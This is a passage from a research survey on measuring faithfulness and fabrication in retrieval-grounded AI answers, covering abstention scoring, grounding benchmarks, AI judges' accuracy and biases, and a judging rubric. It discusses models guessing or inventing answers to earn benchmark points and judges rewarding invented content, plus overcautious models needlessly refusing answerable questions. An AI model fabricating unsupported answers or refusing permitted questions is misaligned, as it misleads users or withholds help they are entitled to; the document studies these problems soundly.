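| Gemma 2 27B | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

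"Wrong" here means that the answer didn't match the known correct one, so this measures factuality. A correct answer from memory counts as a success even though the documents don't support it. RIKER avoids this problem because questions about its absent entities have no correct answer for a model to remember.

Insufficient documents can also be worse than none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The two percentages seem to be based on different sets of questions. They match a test on 500 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. There, 10.2% would be 51 of all 500 questions, and 66.1% would be 183 of the 277 with insufficient context. Even if all 51 errors without documents were among those 277 questions, Gemma's error rate on them would have been at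 most about 18%. On that reading, the insufficient documents made Gemma much more likely to answer wrongly.

Joren and colleagues suggest that giving a model any context may increase its confidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents but only 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that fall is desirable, since many of the documents did contain the answer.

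The benchmark *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by asking each question with and without its evidence. It has 54 questions about fictional companies, products and people, each with documents that answer it and documents that only share its keywords. Removing the useful documents makes every question unanswerable but leaves plausible distractors. The prompt tells the model to say it can't answer if the evidence is missing. A model that always abstains gets only the unanswerable versions right, and a model that always answers does the opposite. No model exceeded 90% accuracy on the whole benchmark, but that score also covers skills such as arithmetic and reading tables.

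### Making a wrong answer cost more than an abstention

Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) finds this scoring in nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, and argues that it is a main reason why models keep guessing. Only a guess can earn a point when a model doesn't know the answer, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks favour models that guess. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the problem, because a guess can still earn a point when the search fails to find the answer.

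Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and stating it in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer when it is more than t confident and abstain otherwise. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with a 95% chance of being right scores 0.8 points on average, and one with a 25% chance scores −2. If the answer doesn't exist, as in RIKER's absent-fact questions, a guess always loses 3 points.

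Suppose three models face the same 100 questions. The documents give clear evidence for 60 of them, and the models' answers to these are correct 95% of the time. On the other 40, a guess is correct 25% of the time. The guesser answers all 100 questions, the careful model answers only the 60 with clear evidence, and the overcautious model answers only 40 of those 60.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, t = 0.5 | Score, t = 0.75 | Score, t = 0.9 |
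|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 67 | 33 | 0 | 67 | 34 | −32 | −230 |
| Careful | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 54 | 48 | 30 |
| Overcautious | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |

Without a penalty, the guesser beats the careful model by ten points. At t = 0.75, its ten extra correct answers earn 10 points but its 30 extra wrong answers lose 90, so it finishes 80 points behind. The overcautious model scores lower than the careful one at every threshold in the table because it declines questions it could have answered.

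The threshold depends on a judgement about how harmful a wrong answer is, so the right value for a medical question may be far too strict for a trivia quiz. Kalai and colleagues accept that the values may be somewhat arbitrary, but argue that stating the threshold in the prompt at least makes the test fair, because one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main benchmarks all reward guessing.

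The argument for the new rule is based on the mathematics of scoring and a survey of benchmarks. The paper doesn't include an experiment that trains a model under the rule and measures whether it fabricates less. The rule also fits short answers better than long reports, which can mix correct, wrong and hedged claims.

For retrieval-grounded answers, the evaluator also has to decide what counts as correct. If a true answer from memory earns the point, the scoring rewards factuality, and a model can raise its score by answering from memory when the documents don't contain the answer. To reward faithfulness, the evaluator must give the point only to answers that the documents support.

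### When models abstain too often

Rewarding abstention may lead a model to refuse questions it could answer. A model that refused everything would have a fabrication rate of zero on RIKER, so any rate on unanswerable questions needs to be reported with a corresponding rate on answerable ones.

RIKER's results suggest that the trade-off can be small. GLM 4.5 answered 97.7% of the single-document questions correctly at 32K tokens, so it abstained needlessly on at most 2.3% of them. It fabricated answers to about 1% of the absent-fact questions. Each figure comes from the temperature that gave the best result. Real documents are messier, so the trade-off could be larger there.

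In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 11.1% of the questions with sufficient context, more than any other model in the table. It also had the fewest wrong answers on those questions and got 85.7% right, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4o. Its additional abstentions seem to have replaced more wrong answers than correct ones, although the two models differ by only two correct answers out of 63 questions.

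Abstaining seems to lose more correct answers when the context is insufficient. On three public question sets, Joren and colleagues found that the leading models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers came from memory, some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others combined partial information from the documents with information from memory. A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose all of these correct answers.

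That is a real loss if the aim is factuality, but not if the answer has to come from the documents, as with the subscription plan described earlier.

Joren and colleagues tried a less drastic policy, in which the system abstained when the predicted risk of a wrong answer was too high. They predicted that risk from the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its confidence. Lowering the risk cut-off makes the system answer fewer questions but with higher accuracy. Adding the sufficiency label raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by more than 5% over using confidence alone when it answered about 70% of the questions in one set, but made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue.

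Fine-tuning a small Mistral model to abstain was less successful. The training data was 2,000 MuSiQue examples, in which the answers to 400 questions with insufficient context were replaced with "I don't know". After fine-tuning, the model abstained on 2.2% of the test questions, down from 11.8%, and got 74.8% wrong, up from 59.4%. This was one small model with one training recipe, but the result shows that adding abstentions to the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain more often.

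A plain instruction may work better. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot on questions the sources only partly covered. Telling two models to answer only from the supplied material nearly eliminated invented answers. Under that instruction, one model needlessly withheld 7% of the answers it could have given, and the other withheld none. Mohammadi also cites a 2026 test by Setiawan on small models, in which an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

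## Why must a judge score faithfulness and helpfulness separately?

A model that refuses every question looks perfectly faithful, and so does one that only copies sentences from the source, but both can be useless. Another model might answer everything the user asked in clear, fluent prose and invent half of it. If a judge gives each answer one score for overall quality, a middling score doesn't show whether the answer was unhelpful or partly invented.

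### Four answers to one question

Here is an invented passage from a shop's returns policy:

> Customers may return a faulty kettle within 60 days of delivery. They must enclose the order number. The shop pays the return postage and issues a refund within ten working days of receiving the kettle.

A user asks what to enclose with a faulty kettle and when the refund will arrive. Four models answer:

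- Answer A: "Enclose your order number. The shop will refund you within ten working days of receiving the kettle."
- Answer B: "Customers may return a faulty kettle within 60 days of delivery."
- Answer C: "Return the kettle within 60 days of delivery. Enclose your order number and the original receipt. You will get your refund within 48 hours."
- Answer D: "The shop has won several awards for its customer service."

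Answer B copies a sentence that answers neither part of the question. Answer C addresses both parts, but two of its four claims are unsupported, because the passage doesn't mention a receipt and gives a different time for the refund. C is helpful only in that it gives the kind of information the user asked for. Someone who relied on it could waste time looking for a receipt.

Suppose faithfulness runs from 1 (no claims supported) to 5 (all supported), and helpfulness runs from 1 (neither part of the question addressed) to 5 (both addressed). The single quality score is the average of the two. The gate first rejects answers that don't address the question, then passes each remaining answer only if all its claims are supported.

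| Answer | Faithfulness | Helpfulness | Single score | Gate, then grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | Pass |
| B | 5 | 1 | 3 | Fail (doesn't address the question) |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | Fail (unsupported claims) |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fail (doesn't address the question) |

The single score ranks C above B, although a user who can't check the policy is better off with B. Changing the weights can fix this. If faithfulness has weight w and helpfulness has weight 1 − w, B scores 1 + 4w and C scores 5 − 2w, so B ranks higher only when w is above two-thirds. A judge asked for "overall quality" applies unstated weights, which may vary from one answer to the next.

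The gate correctly passes only A, but it gives B, C and D the same failing result. Only two of those three contain an unsupported claim, so the failure rate would overstate the fabrication rate.

Separate scores keep all of this information. Whether B is better than C still depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be, but the scores let the evaluator make that decision openly.

FACTS Multimodal, a test of questions about images, shows the same problem with real models. It measures how often answers cover the essential facts and how often they avoid contradicting known facts. Cheng and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8%. For GPT-5, the figures were 59.9% and 64.7%. The combined score counts only answers that do both. It was 46.9% for Gemini and 44.1% for GPT-5, a gap smaller than the margin of error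 on either score. The combined scores alone make the two models look much alike.

### FACTS Grounding's two phases

The gate in the kettle example works like the one in FACTS Grounding, the Google benchmark whose scores appeared earlier. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which has 1,719 requests, about half of them private. Each request comes with a document, and the documents average about 2,500 tokens.

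They added the gate because a model could otherwise raise its score by giving short, evasive answers. In one of their examples, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a research report. The answer is that wind energy is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". This is faithful to the report, but it leaves out the costs, locations and effects on wildlife that the user would want.

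Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), the announcement of the benchmark, describes the two phases in this order:

1. Eligibility. Each judge lists the instructions in the request, checks whether the answer follows them, and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. It also sees a baseline answer for comparison. The answer is ineligible only if all the judges report major issues.
2. Grounding. Each judge passes the answer if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support.

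An ineligible answer counts as a failure even if it is fully grounded. The order of the phases doesn't affect the final score, because an answer has to pass both.

The first version used three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues chose models from different developers because models rated their own answers about 3% higher on average than those of other models.

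To choose the grounding prompts, they tried seven templates with each judge on 402 answers that people had already labelled, and picked the template with the highest macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers, where F1 combines precision and recall, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. When GPT-4o judged each answer as a whole, it agreed with the human labels 85% of the time but passed 94% of the ungrounded answers. Most of the answers were grounded, so accepting all of them would have given about the same agreement. With a template that required a verdict and a supporting excerpt for each sentence, GPT-4o passed only 32% of the ungrounded answers, although it also rejected 17% of the grounded ones.

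For eligibility, they tested two prompts on another 450 answers, one with only the user's request and one that also included the document. All three judges did better without the document, perhaps because its contents distracted them from the request.

The gate seems lenient. The published error rates appear to mean that, even with the better prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of the ineligible answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 74% and GPT-4o missed 81%. If so, a gate that requires all three judges to agree would catch at most 19% of them. Jacovi and colleagues wanted the gate to remove only the worst answers, so that the benchmark would still mainly measure grounding.

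The gate lowered the models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. The gap between the two was within the margin of error both before and after the gate, so the change in first place means little. The drops understate how many answers were ineligible, because ineligible answers that were also ungrounded had already failed.

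The second version keeps the requests and the gate but uses two newer judges and a slightly different grounding prompt. Cheng and colleagues again chose the judges and prompt by macro-F1, which was about 65% for both judges. The first version's judges had scored 70–71% on a different set of answers but scored only 53–60% on the new set, so the 65% doesn't mean the new judges are worse. Because the judges and prompt changed, a model's scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

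### Putting the criteria in order

Ragas, the toolkit described earlier, scores an answer's faithfulness and its relevance to the question separately. Separate scores work well for diagnosing a system's problems, but they are less useful for choosing between two systems when one is more relevant and the other is more faithful.

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, propose comparing two answers on four criteria in a fixed order:

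1. Refusal. If only one answer declines, decide whether the sources justify declining.
2. Faithfulness. If both answers attempt the question, prefer the one whose claims the sources support.
3. Completeness. If they are equally faithful, prefer the one that covers more of the essential information.
4. Conciseness. If they are equally complete, prefer the one without extra material, even if that material is accurate.

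In the kettle example, this order ranks the answers A, B, C, D. It avoids the single score's mistake, but it gives faithfulness absolute priority. A thorough answer with 20 supported claims and one trivial error would rank below a single copied sentence, though few users would prefer the sentence.

Xu and colleagues built ContextualJudgeBench to test whether judges can apply these criteria. The benchmark contains 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries in eight groups of about 250. Some pairs come from existing human ratings. For others, a language model wrote a refusal or an unfaithful answer, or altered a good answer by leaving something out or padding it with quotations. The two answers in a pair are usually similar in length, except in the conciseness groups.

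Each judge sees every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and has to choose the right one both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for four judges and for Ragas.

| What the judge should prefer | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | SFRJudge-70B | GPT-4o | Ragas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer over a needless refusal | 96.0% | 92.0% | 87.6% | 64.0% | 62.4% |
| A justified refusal over an invented answer | 48.4% | 52.0% | 32.4% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
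| The more faithful answer | 84.4% | 72.0% | 60.8% | 68.0% | 78.8% |
| The more faithful summary | 59.2% | 50.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% | 54.4% |
| The more complete answer | 48.4% | 41.2% | 40.8% | 39.6% | 22.4% |
| The more complete summary | 63.7% | 60.6% | 53.4% | 56.2% | 23.1% |
| The more concise answer | 15.3% | 20.4% | 44.7% | 12.9% | – |
| The more concise summary | 27.0% | 26.2% | 36.1% | 22.5% | – |
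| Average | 55.3% | 51.9% | 51.4% | 45.8% | – |

These judges date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI's o1, which had the highest average of the 20 models tested, almost always recognised a needless refusal but recognised a justified one less than half the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges prefer answers with concrete content. A developer who used such a judge to improve a system would reward the system for inventing answers to unanswerable questions.

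Tools that measure only whether the sources support an answer did well on faithfulness. The MiniCheck classifier chose the more faithful answer 83.2% of the time and the more faithful summary 70.4% of the time, and on summaries it beat all the general judges. But it preferred a justified refusal only 20.4% of the time, so refusals need a separate check. Ragas did poorly on completeness, partly because it first had to rate the two answers as equally faithful, so small differences between its faithfulness scores could have caused many of the failures.

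Judges also reached correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and identify which criterion had decided each verdict. When the researchers counted a verdict as correct only if the judge had also used the right criterion, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average. The drop was largest for completeness and conciseness.

Judges improved slightly overall when the prompt gave only the relevant criterion instead of all four, with the largest gains on conciseness and justified refusals. Separate prompts therefore reduce confusion between criteria, but they don't make the judge reliable on any of them.

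Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, adapted the ordered approach to questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They added correctness after faithfulness, since an answer can stick to the retrieved passages and still reach the wrong legal conclusion. They dropped conciseness, partly because it is subjective for legal answers. If the passages don't contain the answer, the only criterion is whether the model abstained. Of 3,600 comparisons between answers, 1,220 produced a clear preference, and the rest were ties. Language models judged these comparisons, so the labels may contain the judges' errors.

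### How citations and length influence people and judges

People also confuse helpfulness with support. An early study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), had people rate answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Systems with more accurate citations tended to be rated less useful. The study suggests this was because some systems copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which makes citations accurate but answers less useful. Average usefulness ratings ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62, and a pattern across four systems could easily be a coincidence. The products have also changed since 2023.

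Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected much more data for *Search Arena*. They ran a public website from March to May 2025 where users asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and could vote for the better one. Users cast 12,652 votes on 13 models.

They analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of each competitor from the results of paired contests. They added a term for differences between the answers, such as length. If p is the probability that users prefer answer A to answer B, then:

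log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = strength of A − strength of B + β × d

Here d is the standardised difference in the feature, and β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. For length, β was 0.334, so between two equally strong models, a length advantage of one unit would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 58%. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, which gives about 55%.

The researchers then used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Users preferred answers with more supporting citations (β = 0.29) and, almost as strongly, answers with more irrelevant citations (β = 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no statistically significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

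The analysis is correlational, as they acknowledge. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways, and the language model may have mislabelled some citations. An experiment could settle this by adding irrelevant or invented references to one of two identical answers and measuring how often people or AI judges change their preference. Still, the result is plausible, because users can't see that a citation is irrelevant unless they open the page. A judge trained to predict these votes will probably learn to reward citations regardless of what they support.

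AI judges can favour longer answers too. In ContextualJudgeBench, judges did better when the right answer was the longer one. They scored very low in the group that tests concise answers, where the right answer averaged 116 tokens and the wrong one 281. Xu and colleagues attribute these low scores to a preference for length. Some of the wrong answers were good answers padded with quotations from the source, which may also have made them look better supported.

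The scoring method can produce the opposite bias, towards shorter answers. Franzone and colleagues tested models on ContextualJudgeBench by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the two answers. They scored each answer by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities, as earlier benchmarks had done. Each logarithm is zero or negative, so every extra token tends to lower the total. If the average is −0.5 per token, a 10-token answer scores −5 and a 40-token answer scores −20. Most of the models favoured shorter answers and did only slightly better than chance. Dividing the total by the number of tokens reduces this bias, and Franzone and colleagues did so on their own legal benchmark. They also found that balancing the lengths of the training examples greatly improved the models' judgements of legal answers.

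Other recent work suggests that length doesn't always decide the verdict. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared different kinds of judge, including one that writes out its verdicts and a reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score. Both tended to move away from the longer answer when the correct one was shorter. The judge that writes out its verdicts was much more sensitive to the order of the answers, changing its verdict on 21.9% of items, compared with 0.2% for the reward model, which scores one answer at a time. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of length by planting an error in one of two answers, then presenting the pair in versions that differ in style and length. A good judge should find the same error in every version.

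### Should true but unsourced additions count against an answer?

Suppose a leaflet gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, and a model adds that many cold remedies also contain it. This is true and could prevent an overdose, but the leaflet doesn't mention it. The addition lowers the answer's faithfulness score under a strict rule but not under a permissive one.

The strict view is common in tests that supply the documents. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) prompts models to use only the supplied text and to reply "I don't know" if it doesn't contain enough information. FACTS also instructs models not to use outside knowledge.

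One argument for strictness is that readers of a retrieval-grounded answer will assume everything in it came from the sources. An unsourced addition gains credibility from documents that don't support it, and the reader can't tell whether it is true. Strictness also makes the judge's job easier. A judge that lets true additions pass has to determine which additions are true. If it relies on its own memory to do so, it may share the misconceptions of the model it is judging.

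The permissive view is that a good answer often needs more than the source contains. A helpful expert would explain an abbreviation or mention an obvious danger, and penalising this may train models to withhold useful information. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges' bias towards their own answers, uses a permissive judge prompt. The judge marks an answer as unfaithful if it clearly contradicts the context, or if it uses outside information in a task that calls for sticking to the context, such as summarisation. Otherwise the answering model may use its own knowledge, even if the judge can't verify it.

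The two views lead to the same judgments about summaries and any prompt that bans outside knowledge, but to different ones about open questions where the documents are only there to help. For those questions, the permissive prompt has a serious weakness as a measure of fabrication, because it lets a judge accept an invented detail as readily as a true one if the context doesn't contradict it. Checking each addition against a reliable outside source would fix this, but that is a factuality check, which takes time and money and introduces its own errors.

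The better rule, which is close to RAGTruth's, is to mark every unsourced addition as unsupported and record separately whether it is true. The warning about cold remedies then lowers the faithfulness score but can raise the scores for factuality and helpfulness. An evaluator can calculate a permissive rate from these labels but cannot recover the strict rate from a permissive judge's labels, because that judge never flags the additions.

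A model can also reduce the problem by marking its additions, for example with "The leaflet doesn't mention this, but many cold remedies also contain paracetamol." The reader can then tell that the claim didn't come from the leaflet. The addition still breaks an instruction to use only the documents, so the evaluator should count marked and unmarked additions separately.

### A rubric for faithfulness

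To score helpfulness, the judge needs a separate prompt that contains the request, the answer, and an instruction to check whether the answer addresses each part of the request. The FACTS tests suggest leaving the document out of this prompt.

The rubric below is for the faithfulness prompt, which contains the question, the sources and one answer. Several lines adapt ideas from the FACTS templates. An evaluator should first try the rubric on human-labelled answers, since the best FACTS template varied between judges.

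1. *Judge only whether the sources support the answer. Ignore its length, style and usefulness.* Judges improve slightly when the prompt gives them a single criterion, and without this line they may reward an answer for being thorough.

2. *Use only the supplied sources as evidence. Do not use your own knowledge, except for trivial facts such as the number of months in a year.* Otherwise the judge may pass a claim because it sounds familiar. The exception keeps it from rejecting simple conversions and inferences.

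3. *Check each sentence in turn. If it makes several claims, check each one separately, and keep any hedges, negations, numbers and dates.* For all three of the original FACTS judges, the best template worked through the answer sentence by sentence. Dropping a hedge, as noted earlier, makes a claim stronger.

4. *Label each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not in the sources". A claim is supported if the sources state it or if it clearly follows from them.* Separate labels for contradictions and additions let the evaluator distinguish a garbled date from an invented event. The second sentence allows paraphrase and simple arithmetic.

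5. *For each supported claim, copy the shortest excerpt that proves it. If you cannot find one, do not label the claim "supported".* The excerpt lets a person check the verdict quickly, and software can confirm that it really appears in the source.

6. *A citation is not evidence. Check what the cited source states.* Without this line, a judge might accept a claim because it has a reference attached, as users seem to do. Like Ragas, this rubric checks claims against all the sources together, so citation accuracy needs a separate check.

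7. *If a claim is not in the sources, label it that way even if you believe it is true. Note whether the answer presents it as outside knowledge.* This gives the strict count and identifies the additions that the evaluator may later want to check or excuse.

8. *Label greetings, questions and pure opinions "no support needed".* An evaluator can then leave them out of the total, so that a model can't improve its rate by adding pleasantries.

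9. *If the answer declines, label it "abstained". If it states that the sources lack the information, check whether that is true.* The label keeps a refusal from getting a perfect score. But "the policy doesn't give a refund date" is itself a claim, and for the kettle it would be false.

10. *Do not give an overall score.* Software can calculate the rate by claim or by answer from the labels, whereas a judge's overall score would bring back the hidden weights that ranked answer C above answer B.

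## How reliably do AI judges detect unsupported claims?

Most published fabrication rates are based on an AI judge's verdicts. To test a judge, evaluators run it on claims or answers that people have already labelled, then compare the two sets of labels. They treat the human labels as correct ("gold labels"), although annotators make mistakes too. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported items that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported items that it passes.

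### Balanced accuracy and kappa

Accuracy, the share of all items on which the judge matches the gold labels, can be misleading when unsupported items are rare. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives an example, although it isn't about retrieved sources. People accepted 122 of 130 model outputs as faithful and rejected eight. GPT-5 agreed with them on 122 of the 130, an accuracy of 93.8%, but detected only one of the eight outputs that people rejected. A judge that accepted everything would have had the same accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people on 125 outputs, only three more than GPT-5, but detected six of the eight.

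Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, shows this difference. A judge that accepts every claim scores 50%, the same as guessing, however rare the errors are. GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 12.5% and a specificity of 99.2%, so its balanced accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 86.3% for Claude.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for choosing a judge that will compare models. They show that it is equivalent to Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The reason J matters is that a judge's errors change a model's measured rate as follows:

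measured rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

Suppose two models have true rates of 5% and 10%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so J is 0.7. The measured rates will be 13.5% and 17%. Both are too high, and the gap between the models has shrunk from 5 points to 3.5, or 0.7 times its true size. A judge with a higher J preserves more of the gap. This calculation assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, which is a strong assumption.

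Many studies report Cohen's kappa (κ) instead, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example above, both GPT-5 and the human annotators accepted nearly everything, so they would have agreed on 92.5% of outputs by chance. GPT-5's observed agreement of 93.8% gives a κ of only 0.18, while Claude's is 0.69.

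### Judges on four sets of summaries

Tamber and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing seven trained classifiers and six prompted language models on four sets of human-labelled summaries. The sets are AggreFact, which contains summaries by models that predate ChatGPT, the summaries in RAGTruth, the meeting summaries in TofuEval, and FaithBench. The language models judged each set with three prompts, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy for seven of the 13 verifiers, each with the method that gave it the best average.

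| Verifier | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78.4% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 58.3% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.3% | 81.6% | 70.1% | 66.6% | 74.4% |
| MiniCheck 7B (classifier) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
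| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 68.5% | 72.6% | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (classifier) | 73.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.1% |

GPT-4o had the best average, 77.4%, which means that its miss rate and false-alarm rate averaged 22.6%. Larger models usually did better, but a trained classifier with 7 billion parameters came close to general models ten times its size. HHEM did fairly well for its size, but it reached only 67.7% on RAGTruth, even though its developers had trained it partly on that dataset.

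On FaithBench, the best result with any prompt was 68.8%, from o3-mini. Scores are low partly because of how Bao and colleagues chose the articles. They ran five detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, on summaries by ten models, and shortlisted articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. When two detectors disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so if they disagreed on every summary in a set, their accuracies would average 50%, even if both were excellent on ordinary summaries. FaithBench therefore measures how judges handle hard cases, and it is especially difficult for the detectors used to select those cases.

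Measured accuracy also depends on how disputed labels are treated. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label any annotator chose, then counted Questionable summaries as hallucinated and Benign ones as acceptable. In their own test, no detector exceeded a balanced accuracy of 58%, and GPT-4o reached 56.3%. Tamber and colleagues instead used the majority label and dropped the Questionable and Benign summaries, and GPT-4o scored 62.5% with a prompt from the same source. Some of the detectors' errors in the original test were probably on summaries that people also disagreed about.

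### Showing the judge annotated examples

Tamber and colleagues then built FaithJudge, which gives a language model human-annotated answers based on the same source. When the model judges a FaithBench summary, the prompt also includes the other nine summaries of that article, with hallucinated spans marked and labelled by annotators. These examples raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 68.8% to 84.0%. GPT-4o reached 79.5%, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed at about 61%, so a small model may be unable to use the examples. A majority vote of several models did no better on this test than o3-mini alone.

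The confusion matrix, which cross-tabulates the judge's verdicts with the human labels, gives o3-mini's results in detail:

| Human label | Flagged by FaithJudge | Passed by FaithJudge | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 | 81% |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 | 57% |
| Benign | 34 | 50 | 40% |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 | 13% |

The 84.0% figure covers only the Unwanted and Consistent rows, where sensitivity is 81.3% and specificity is 86.7%. FaithJudge flagged 349 of these 599 summaries, while annotators had labelled 396 Unwanted, so it still understates the hallucination rate. Its verdicts on the other two groups were close to chance.

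Adding more examples raised sensitivity considerably and lowered specificity slightly. The examples probably help because different models tend to make errors at the same places in an article, so the annotations direct the judge to those places. Compared with a standard prompt, the method also raised balanced accuracy on RAGTruth, from 75% to 85% on business overviews, from 82% to 85% on question answering, and from 80% to 85% on summaries.

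FaithJudge's better verdicts led to a better ranking of the ten FaithBench models. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge ranked six in the opposite order from human labels, while Vectara's original leaderboard, which used HHEM, reversed 16. HHEM's errors may not account for all 16 reversals, because the leaderboard covers many other articles.

FaithJudge needs annotated answers about the same source as the answer it is judging, so it can't check answers about a new document. A company could have people annotate several answers about each of its documents, but that would require much of the labour the judge is supposed to save. The method suits a fixed benchmark, where people annotate answers about each source once and every new model then answers questions about the same sources. Even there, a newer model might make mistakes unlike any in the annotated examples, and the judge could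 be less accurate on those.

### Longer sources and natural errors

Most FaithBench passages are shorter than 400 words, while a deployed system may retrieve many pages. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark with sources of up to 94,000 characters, although half are under about 2,800. It contains 3,224 answers by three models to questions from existing datasets. To find more hallucinations, the researchers kept questions where the largest model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. Two to six people labelled each sentence, and about 35% of the answers contained at least one unfaithful sentence.

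The main judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that was already old when the paper came out. Its sensitivity was 82.1%, but only 60.1% of its flags were correct (its precision). Adding examples of its mistakes to the prompt didn't help, and neither did an automatic prompt optimiser. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that the researchers trained for the task did slightly worse than the prompted judge.

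Chen and colleagues report a lower F1 score for the judge on RAGTruth's question answering (0.617) than on TRIVIA+ (0.694). Balanced accuracy, calculated from the published scores, is higher on RAGTruth (about 83%) than on TRIVIA+ (about 77%). The judge separates good answers from bad ones better on RAGTruth, but its F1 is lower there because the test answers contain fewer hallucinations, so false alarms make up a larger share of its flags.

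All the detectors did worse on long sources. The judge's F1 was 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters, 0.72 for those of up to 5,000, and 0.62 for longer ones. The trained Mistral model's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50. These drops could partly reflect a different share of hallucinated answers for long sources, since F1 depends on that share. Still, many retrieval systems put far more than 5,000 characters, or about two pages, in the prompt.

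TRIVIA+ also shows why evaluators shouldn't test judges on planted errors alone. An older benchmark, HaluEval, contains wrong answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on request. The Mistral model reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval. On RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, whose errors arose naturally, it reached only 0.67 and 0.66. Planted errors seem to have a recognisable style, and a detector can learn that style instead of checking the source.

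Scoring an AI judge against another AI judge's labels instead of human gold labels is misleading. When Chen and colleagues did this, the F1 of the judge with examples in its prompt rose from 0.692 to 0.929. The labels came from a judge with nearly the same prompt, so the higher score mostly measured how consistently the two versions made the same mistakes.

### Checking citations against people's verdicts

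A citation judge has a narrower task than the judges above, because it compares one sentence with one cited source. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on this task. TREC is a long-running series of search system evaluations, for which the US standards agency NIST supplies the assessors. Forty-five systems answered questions on 36 topics, and the assessors and GPT-4o each rated whether a sentence had full, partial or no support in the first passage it cited.

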